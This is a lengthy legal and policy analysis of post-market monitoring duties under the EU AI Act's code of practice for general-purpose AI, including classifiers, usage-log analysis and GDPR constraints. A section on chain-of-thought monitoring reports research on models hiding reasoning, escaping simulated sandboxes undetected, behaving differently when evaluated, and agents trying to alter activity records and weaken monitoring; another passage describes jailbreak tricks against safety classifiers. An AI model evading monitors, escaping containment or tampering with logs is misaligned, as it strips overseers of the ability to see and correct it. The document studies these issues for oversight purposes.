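A monitoring method that the Code lists only as an example could become compulsory for one company by agreement. If, during a structured dialogue, a developer offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make them binding. These could include monitoring a certain kind of forum, if that counts as part of the mitigation. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer then breaks its commitments.

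Fines are the last step. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, they can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 million could in theory be fined EUR 15 million, three quarters of its turnover, but this is unlikely because the Commission must respect proportionality.

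The article lists four grounds:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access for an evaluation.

The Commission must find, on each ground, that the company acted intentionally or negligently. To fine our signatory on the first ground, it would have to show that Article 55 required more monitoring than the company did, and that the company knew or should have known this, which could be difficult. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". It is hard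 to call a company negligent if it wrote down a reasonable interpretation and followed it, but a company that never discussed the question does not have this defence.

The second ground is much easier to prove. If the company replies to a request by claiming to monitor public sources, when in fact one engineer sometimes checks social media, the Commission could fine it for a misleading answer without settling what Article 55 requires. In my view, a signatory with a gap in its monitoring faces more legal risk from misdescribing the gap than from having it.

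When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments made in codes of practice. Article 101 leaves open whether this lowers the fine because the company signed or raises it because the company broke its commitments, and presumably it could do either. Before any decision, the company receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply. It can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

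In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have infringed the Act. A missing channel would not meet this test without an actual danger. Downstream companies can lodge complaints, and if a complaint has led to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. A business customer who had found a serious failure and had no idea where to report it would have an obvious reason to complain.

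The Office has stronger powers over a developer's own products. Since the 2026 amendment it has been the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. It can inspect business premises in the EU, order a company to retain data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income on a company that does not cooperate. These powers are for enforcing the Act's rules on systems, not Article 55. But the Office may use what it collects "for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems broad enough to cover a case about the model.

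### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* has the best public account of its questions, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen. The Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

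The Office's first requests included questions on post-market monitoring and on evaluator access, the other firm duty in Measure 3.5. The exact questions are not public, and it would matter a great deal whether the Office wanted a general description or an explanation for each source a company does not use.

It is also unclear which companies received the requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia did. But Euractiv links that number to questions about copyright and reports only that "some" developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with several of them.

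Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may mislead. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, although any answer it gives must be correct. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from others, and developers must supply what the Commission requests. Euractiv reports that in practice the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one, and that a company risks a fine only if it ignores that too. Relying on this would be risky for a developer, because Article 101 does not require a second request.

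The Commission's public tone has hardened since then. Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

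The monitoring rules may be hard to apply to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment at all. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, so a signatory would gain little by arguing that an escape during internal testing falls outside post-market monitoring.

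According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. A company without a channel for learning about incidents would have trouble answering the first question, because it could report the incidents it knew of but could not be very confident that there had been no others.

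The Office may not be able to check such answers. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders, which complained that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations and called for the capacity to verify them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that developers' wide discretion under codes and standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, and that regulators lack the tools for more than intermittent oversight. I find this persuasive for monitoring, because the Office can see what a company submits, but the submission won't mention a source that nobody consulted unless an official thinks to ask about it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicts that the Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will decide whether developers treat the Code as a serious framework or as a voluntary gesture.

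### What the AI Office tells signatories informally

The AI Office gave its presentation on usage data to the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026, two weeks before its enforcement powers began. It argued that such data can complement the tests done before release and help developers identify risks that emerge later, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

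The presentation is not binding, and both published accounts of the meeting state only that analysing usage "can" or "could" support monitoring. Signatories have to interpret the chapter in line with certain guidance, but a talk at a meeting is not obviously guidance of that kind. Even formal guidance would not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

A meeting in which the AI Office explained the benefits of analysing usage data may still matter in a dispute. After such a meeting, a signatory that analyses no usage data will find it harder to claim that it seriously considered the method, or that it could not have known what the AI Office expected. The second claim is relevant to negligence. If most developers start analysing usage data after such meetings, the minimum for "appropriate" monitoring may also rise.

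No published guidance on monitoring appears to have followed. In June the Office invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified external evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026), but signatories are already bound to provide for that source. For the sources they may choose between, they still have to rely on the text of the Code, a presentation and whatever they can infer from the Office's questions.

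## The developer's own usage data

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can record every prompt and answer. These records cover more of the model's use than any other source, and they are available sooner.

Three of the eleven example methods in Measure 3.5 draw on usage data: privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis, records of breaches of the model's use restrictions, and monitoring of hidden reasoning.

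### From a log entry to a banned account

A log entry usually holds the prompt, the answer, the time, the account, the model version and technical details such as the internet address. Everything apart from the text is metadata, and a developer can learn a lot from it without reading the text. For instance, a program is probably running an account that sends 4,000 nearly identical requests in one night. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also mentions watermarks in this context, which are hidden patterns in a model's output. If a fake photograph appears on social media, a watermark can show the developer that its model made it.

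No company has enough staff to read millions of conversations, so a program called a classifier first scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful. Language models make good classifiers, but running one on every exchange could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both reduced this cost by using two stages. Google's first stage is a "probe", a very small classifier that uses the numbers Gemini computes internally while it processes a prompt. Gemini has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyber-attacks. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is very low and treats it as an attack if the score is very high. A language model checks only the prompts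 in between. When the language model checked 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions. One sent about 10% of traffic from a first stage to a second that uses more compute. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous system. It also evaluates each answer together with its prompt, because attackers had found ways to make either look innocent alone. Some scattered a question through computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings".

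Companies build these systems mainly to block harmful answers, which the Code treats as a safety mitigation. The systems also provide monitoring information if the company records what they flag.

A flag only gives an investigator reason to read the exchange in context and check what else the account has done. The autumn edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company's approach as looking for patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than at isolated exchanges. For example, a request to translate a political comment into Spanish is harmless on its own, but not when it is one of 300 such requests under different names.

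The investigator also looks for other accounts that the same people run, which may share a payment card, an internet address, working hours or a set of pasted instructions. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claims to be in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website full of copied academic work, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI's models had not written the site's content, so the company could not have found the whole operation in its own logs.

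After banning an account, the developer should record the breach. The Code's example covers both breaches and "subsequent incidents arising from such breaches", so a count of banned accounts would leave out the incidents. A useful record would include the rule the user broke, the model version, how the user got past the safeguards and any harm that followed. The harm is the hardest to record, because it usually happens where the developer cannot see it.

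### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99.9% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even with such an excellent classifier, only about one in a thousand flagged conversations would be dangerous.

If 1,000 out of a billion conversations are dangerous, a classifier that catches 999 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about a million false alarms. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 33,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 20 people.

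If a second check is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1,000 false alarms remain and the company misses one more dangerous conversation. About half of the remaining flags are then real, and one person could review them all in under two weeks.

The two checks usually make related mistakes. If a small classifier flags a toxicologist's question as dangerous, a larger one often will too. If the second check repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 false alarms remain and only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

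| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | – |
| After the first check | 999 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After a second check with unrelated mistakes | 998 | about 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| After a second check that repeats 10% of the false alarms | 998 | about 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

False alarms also affect some users more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% in a harder one. A working chemist would therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than the average user. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions, so the problem may shrink.

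Anthropic's newer system would produce 500,000 flags per billion exchanges. If one exchange in a million were harmful, at most one flag in 500 would be correct, even if the system caught every harmful exchange. If one in 10,000 were harmful, up to a fifth of the flags could be correct. Developers can only estimate the true rate, because they don't know how many harmful exchanges their classifiers missed.

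For the same reason, the figure of 99.9% for dangerous conversations is much harder to verify than the false alarm rate. A company can read a sample of its flags and count the mistakes. But it would have to read about a million or more randomly sampled conversations to find one dangerous conversation that was missed.

Companies therefore hire people to attack the system. In more than 1,700 hours of such testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight of Anthropic's target questions from the final version. An intermediate version also withstood the attackers in Anthropic's bounty programme, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools. Google's probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. A catch rate of 99.9% thus probably overstates how often the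 system catches determined attackers, who matter most for systemic risk.

Counting flags per account helps. If false alarms were random, fewer than one in 6,000 honest users with 100 conversations each would collect three or more flags, while someone who made three dangerous requests would almost always collect that many. False alarms are not random, as the chemist's case shows, but seeing the whole account gives an investigator a much better chance of telling a chemist from a poisoner.

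### Grouping conversations without reading them

Classifiers find only the kinds of misuse they were trained to find. To discover unexpected uses, a developer needs an overview of its traffic. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to provide one. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues present it in *Clio* (2024) as a way to study real use while protecting privacy. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

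Clio works in four steps, as *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains:

1. A language model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details.
2. Another model converts these descriptions into numbers so that the system can group similar conversations. The system deletes groups with few users or conversations, for example fewer than 50.
3. A third model writes a summary of each group.
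4. A fourth model, the auditor, scores each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces the instructions for the first step, which show how Anthropic tried to balance privacy and safety. The model must leave out all proper nouns and use at most two sentences, but it should not avoid harmful topics, because "specificity around potentially harmful conversations is necessary for effective monitoring".

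Anthropic later applied Clio to more than four million conversations to find out which work tasks people use Claude for. Its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* still gives Clio as an example of how the company analyses usage in aggregate.

Clio protects privacy mainly by instructing language models, which do not always follow the instructions. *CLIOPATRA* shows that private information can still leak into the summaries. *Urania* (2025) proposes a successor with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a published result. In the basic version, a parameter called epsilon sets the limit. At an epsilon of 1, adding or removing one person can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees difficult to achieve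 for a system that writes detailed summaries.

Stronger privacy protections make rare misuse harder to detect. If only twelve conversations in a month were about making a nerve agent, Clio would delete the group for being too small. Differential privacy has the same effect by design, because a result that barely depends on any one person cannot reveal what one dangerous person did. These tools are therefore better suited to detecting large-scale misuse, such as spam or political manipulation, than to finding a lone weapon builder, for which they work poorly. A signatory that relied on them alone would have a serious gap in its monitoring of chemical and biological risks.

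### What OpenAI has found in its logs

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covered ten cases of scams, covert influence and cyber threats. These included operations from China, a likely job scam from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran.

In many of the later discoveries, the operators used ChatGPT for their office work. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports that described a much wider effort against critics at home and abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). A company that counted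 only successful misuse would have missed the most important evidence in this account.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. The operators also had ChatGPT polish work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

OpenAI's report of October 2026 covered two campaigns. In the first, Russian operators ran a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks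 and official denials. The local staff wrote much of the centre's published research themselves.

In the second campaign, Iranian operators pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but few people viewed, liked or answered them.

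The Code calls for information about a model's effects, which OpenAI could not get from its logs alone. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed successes in their internal reports, including a response from a member of the European Parliament. Because the operators had good reason to exaggerate to their superiors, OpenAI looked into the campaigns' actual reach. It found that placing stories in established media had worked better than using fake social media accounts.

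The Russian and Iranian groups both used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the VPNs let the Russian operators get past a simple check of internet addresses. The Russians still wrote their prompts mostly in Russian and the Iranians mostly in Persian, though more careful operators could have used another language.

However, the Iranian campaign kept publishing for about 15 months. The earliest article that OpenAI identified dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. OpenAI may have known about the accounts for some of that time, and the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the beginning. Still, even a large developer with an experienced team evidently doesn't always stop such a campaign quickly.

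### Monitoring hidden reasoning

Developers often hide a model's chain of thought from users but can read it themselves. The chain of thought may show a plan that isn't visible in the answer, which makes it especially useful for detecting loss of control.

The Code lists monitoring of hidden chains of thought as an example, and only for models whose parameters are not available for download. But when signatories give independent external evaluators access to a model, they must include its chains of thought, if it has any. A signatory could therefore in principle have to show evaluators a kind of evidence that it does not itself monitor.

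This evidence is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

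AISI first tested how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take the student six minutes. The result suggests that a model can now do much more thinking that leaves no trace in the log, although the test covered maths problems, not planning an attack.

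The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test shows what they can do but doesn't measure how often they do it in ordinary use.

In a third test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped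 unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps.

Together, these results are worrying for developers. If monitors miss more when they see only a model's actions, its written reasoning becomes more important for monitoring, but models are getting better at working without writing out their reasoning.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were told about a monitor. A developer that relies on monitoring its models' reasoning should therefore check whether they still reason as openly in normal use as they did when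 it introduced the monitor.

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully tampered with it. This is a good argument for continuing to read the reasoning and for storing logs where the model cannot change them.

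AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. The decline weakens any claim in a signatory's Model Report that a risk is acceptable because the company would see misbehaviour in the chain of thought. Even if the claim was true of last year's model, the company should test it again for this year's.

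### Use that never reaches the logs

The largest gap in usage data is for open-weight models, because the developer has no logs for downloaded copies. People who want to avoid attention therefore have a reason to use these models.

Under some business contracts, the developer does not store the customer's prompts and answers. Classifiers can still check this traffic as it passes through and stop a harmful answer. But if someone discovers a new kind of attack in March, investigators can't search these customers' February conversations for it. They may also be unable to reconstruct a serious incident, the problem described in the Code's recital on lost and overwritten information.

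Customers can also get some models through a cloud reseller, which sells access under its own contracts and may hold the account records. The developer may then know little about the users unless the reseller reports problems to it. Ten suspicious requests that an investigator could trace to one person on the developer's own service might look like part of a large company's ordinary traffic if they came through a reseller.

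Even complete logs can mislead when users split their work across accounts or developers. Investigators may be able to connect an attacker's accounts, but only if the accounts have something in common. If the attacker uses several developers' models, each developer's logs cover only part of the work. This already happens, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. In the Burke Institute case, the company's logs showed the promotion of a website that others had written without OpenAI's models.

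### What outsiders cannot verify

Nearly all public knowledge about usage data comes from the companies that hold it. Anthropic measured its 0.05% flag rate on its own traffic, and outsiders cannot reproduce that measurement or Clio's summaries because they do not have the conversations.

Misuse reports are also selective. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so a reader cannot tell whether ten cases are most of what the company found or a small fraction. An increase from one report to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence* (2024), Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned against relying too heavily on one of OpenAI's early reports, and that warning still applies.

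Outsiders can sometimes check parts of a case, for instance by examining a website that OpenAI names. This is difficult in the Iranian case because OpenAI did not identify the outlets that published the articles. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting editors who had been fooled, but the public has to take its count of nearly 100 articles on trust. OpenAI also did not name the people or organisations behind the campaign.

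The AI Office can ask a signatory for information that the public never sees. It would learn fairly little from the number of banned accounts, and more from the share of traffic that the classifiers cover, the proportion of flags that reviewers confirm, and the results of tests in which staff or hired attackers slip known harmful requests into the traffic. These tests are the closest a developer can come to measuring how many harmful requests it misses.

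## EU data protection limits on usage data

EU data protection law applies to usage logs because they connect conversations to people, which is also why they help developers trace misuse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes a prompt tied to an account and what the user writes about an identifiable colleague, patient or former spouse.

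Neither the AI Act nor the Code creates an exemption from the GDPR. The Act leaves the GDPR intact, and a recital in the European Commission's text of the Code describes the safety chapter as complemented by other EU laws. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or EUR 20 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of its basic principles. The AI Act's maximum fine is lower, so on paper a signatory could be fined more for storing too much data than for monitoring too little.

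### What the GDPR requires of a search for misuse

The company that decides why and how to use personal data (the "controller") needs one of six lawful bases to do so. The two realistic bases for searching usage data are a legal obligation to search and a legitimate interest in searching. Consent would not work, because someone planning an attack would refuse it.

Under purpose limitation, a company may use data only for the purposes it specified when it collected the data, or for compatible ones. People type prompts to get answers, so the developer should state in its privacy notice that it also checks prompts for misuse. If it keeps flagged conversations for safety reasons, it cannot simply reuse them to train a shopping assistant. Under a similar rule in the Code, signatories may analyse independent external evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Code has no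 such rule for ordinary users.

Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, a company may process only the personal data its purpose requires, and under storage limitation it may keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so each company has to justify its own. It can't justify keeping old logs just because they might be useful one day.

Responsibility can also shift between companies. When a bank runs its help desk on a developer's model, the bank is normally the data controller and the developer only follows the bank's instructions. If the developer searches the bank's traffic for its own safety purposes, it becomes a controller for that search and needs its own lawful basis. The traffic includes data from the bank's customers, who may never have heard of the developer.

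Scanning on this scale almost certainly requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the safeguards against those risks. A signatory could reuse much of the assessment in the record of key decisions it keeps under Measure 10.1.

### Can Article 55 supply a legal obligation?

Companies have good reason to want legal obligation as their basis for processing usage data, because people can object to processing based on legitimate interests but not to processing that the law requires.

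The GDPR's legal-obligation basis fits some monitoring work, because Article 55 of the AI Act is binding EU law and the GDPR does not require a separate statute for every processing operation. For example, a developer that learns of a death linked to its model must document and report it, which it can hardly do without handling some personal data. The same applies when it answers a request for information under Article 91.

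Article 55 of the AI Act may not be specific enough to justify scanning every conversation. When developers process personal data to meet a legal obligation, the GDPR requires the law that creates the obligation to determine the purpose of the processing and be proportionate. People should also be able to foresee how that law will affect them. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not mention conversations, logs or personal data. Legislators were more specific in Article 19 of the same Act, which requires makers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

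The Code can't create a legal obligation to log usage data, because it is voluntary and offers logging only as an example. In a 2014 opinion on the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's data protection authorities discussed an internet provider that chose to monitor its customers to combat illegal downloading. They wrote that, without a clear and specific duty to monitor, the provider could not rely on legal obligation as its basis for processing personal data. They also wrote that this basis does not cover voluntary commitments that go beyond what the law requires.

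Legal obligation is a suitable basis for processing usage data to handle a known incident, but the search that might uncover one needs another basis. A signatory might argue that Article 55 leaves it no practical alternative, since nobody can assess the risks of a chatbot's use without examining the chats. But the Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled against laws that made telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic data indiscriminately, and the more firmly one reads Article 55 as an order to log everything, the more it resembles those laws.

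### Scanning every chat for weapons queries

A developer might run a classifier over every chat to find people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and have staff read what it flags. To rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, the developer must pass three tests: it pursues a legitimate interest, it needs the data for that interest, and the interests or rights of the people concerned do not take precedence. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, restates these tests.

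**The interest** must be lawful, precise and real, according to the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which gives improving threat detection in an information system as an example. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to help prevent and prosecute crime, because this was unrelated to its business. A developer should therefore rely on its interest in keeping its own product from helping to build weapons, not on a general wish to fight terrorism.

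**Necessity** depends on whether a less intrusive method would work about as well. Checking only accounts that already looked suspicious would miss the first request from a new one. In the earlier example of a billion conversations, a random check of 1% would cover about 10 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. The developer therefore has a good case for running the classifier on every conversation, but a much weaker one for storing them all, because it can discard a chat's text as soon as the classifier gives it a low score. Catching a user who spreads innocent-looking questions over several months does require keeping some history, and safety teams and privacy lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much.

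The balancing test weighs a small chance of mass deaths against the privacy of people who tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. The result depends on how sensitive the data are, what users can reasonably expect, what may happen to them and how well the company protects them. With Anthropic's newest classifier, staff would not need to read 99.95% of exchanges, though nearly all of the flagged ones could be false alarms. The company can reduce the intrusion with a second automated check before anyone reads a flagged chat, a small team of reviewers, and an appeal against bans. It could probably reject users' objections to the scan, since the GDPR allows this on compelling grounds and an opt-out would appeal most to people who intend harm.

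With these safeguards, the weapons scan should pass. A scan for harmful manipulation would be less likely to pass, because the harm is harder to define and the classifier would have to examine political speech.

### Health, politics and suspected crimes

The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal someone's health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. In the Meta case, the Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, whether or not the company was looking for sensitive information. On a literal reading, a single mention of a diagnosis would bring a log of a million chats under the prohibition.

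None of the exceptions fits well. This is the weakest point in the legal case for monitoring, and companies can't fix it by themselves. Users can give explicit consent for their own health data but not for their mother's. The exception for "substantial public interest" needs a basis in EU or national law with specific safeguards for the people concerned, and Article 55 contains no such safeguards. A developer can store less data, but its classifier still has to process every chat. In investigations of covert influence, such as the Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI found, investigators need the political content itself.

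A private company may use data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court held that information about criminal proceedings counts as such data even if no conviction follows. It is less clear whether a company's own note that a user asked for a nerve agent recipe also counts. If it does, every record of serious misuse might need authorisation under national laws that differ between countries. A cautious company would record what the user typed and which usage rule the request broke, without calling the user a criminal. This would also be more accurate, because a classifier can't establish intent.

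### Confidentiality of communications

The ePrivacy Directive forbids outsiders to intercept, store or monitor people's communications without consent, unless legislation allows it. Since 2020 this has applied to messaging apps as well as telephone companies. The rule probably doesn't cover a chat with a model, because the definition of a messaging service refers to exchanges between people. But a model that summarises a group chat or drafts replies in someone's inbox does handle messages between people, and searching those for misuse is legally much riskier. In 2021, the EU passed a temporary law that let messaging services continue to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material, but it did not cover weapons queries.

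### Whether summaries are still personal data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer could keep truly anonymous summaries of its traffic indefinitely. It would still need a lawful basis for making them, because a tool like Anthropic's Clio has to process the conversations first.

The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments about compensation from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about this. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside on 4 September 2025 (*Judgment of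 the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice held that the comments at issue related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025). Whether coded data are personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people behind the codes (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*). However, the duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depends on the original controller's position when it collects the data. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

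If a developer replaces account names in chats with codes it can reverse, the chats remain personal data for the developer. They might be anonymous data for a university that receives them, but only if the text itself doesn't identify anyone. Even then, the developer has to tell its users that it shares the chats.

The text of a chat log is often a bigger problem than the account details attached to it. In May 2026, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent the Commission comments on its plan to make Google's parent company share search data with rivals. According to the comments, the plan's anonymisation protects only the person who typed the search, and the GDPR still applies in full to information about other people in the data. Similarly, if a user writes about their neighbours in a chat, the GDPR still applies to that information after the developer removes the user's account details.

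A summary drawn from thousands of chats, such as "users want help formatting a CV", is almost certainly anonymous. A summary such as "staff at a named clinic ask about a missing pathogen sample" may not be, even if it covers 50 people. A link from a summary to the underlying accounts helps investigators find the people involved, but it also makes the summary personal data for the developer under the GDPR, whatever its wording.

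The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October, may help clarify when usage data counts as anonymous. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), under the draft the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means of identification each is likely to use.

### Five years of incident records

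Under Measure 9.4 of the Code, signatories keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The conflict with the GDPR's storage limitation principle is fairly small, because the period applies to incident records and not to the logs as a whole, and the Measure is "without prejudice" to other EU law, so the GDPR prevails. A company can usually keep the record for five years with codes in place of names, and delete the key to the codes once it has finished investigating and no longer needs the key for legal claims.

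Measure 9.2 also allows signatories to redact incident information to the extent that other EU law requires. The most revealing part is the root cause analysis, which includes the prompts that led to the harm. Signatories must file an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but the root cause analysis isn't due until later, so they have some time to redact it properly. Model Reports, by contrast, go to the AI Office unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, so signatories should keep users' conversations out of them.

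Companies keep ordinary conversations for much less time. The table compares three signatories' consumer products under the terms they published in late 2025. Companies change these terms often.

| Company | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data if the user allows training | Up to two years; classifier scores up to seven years |
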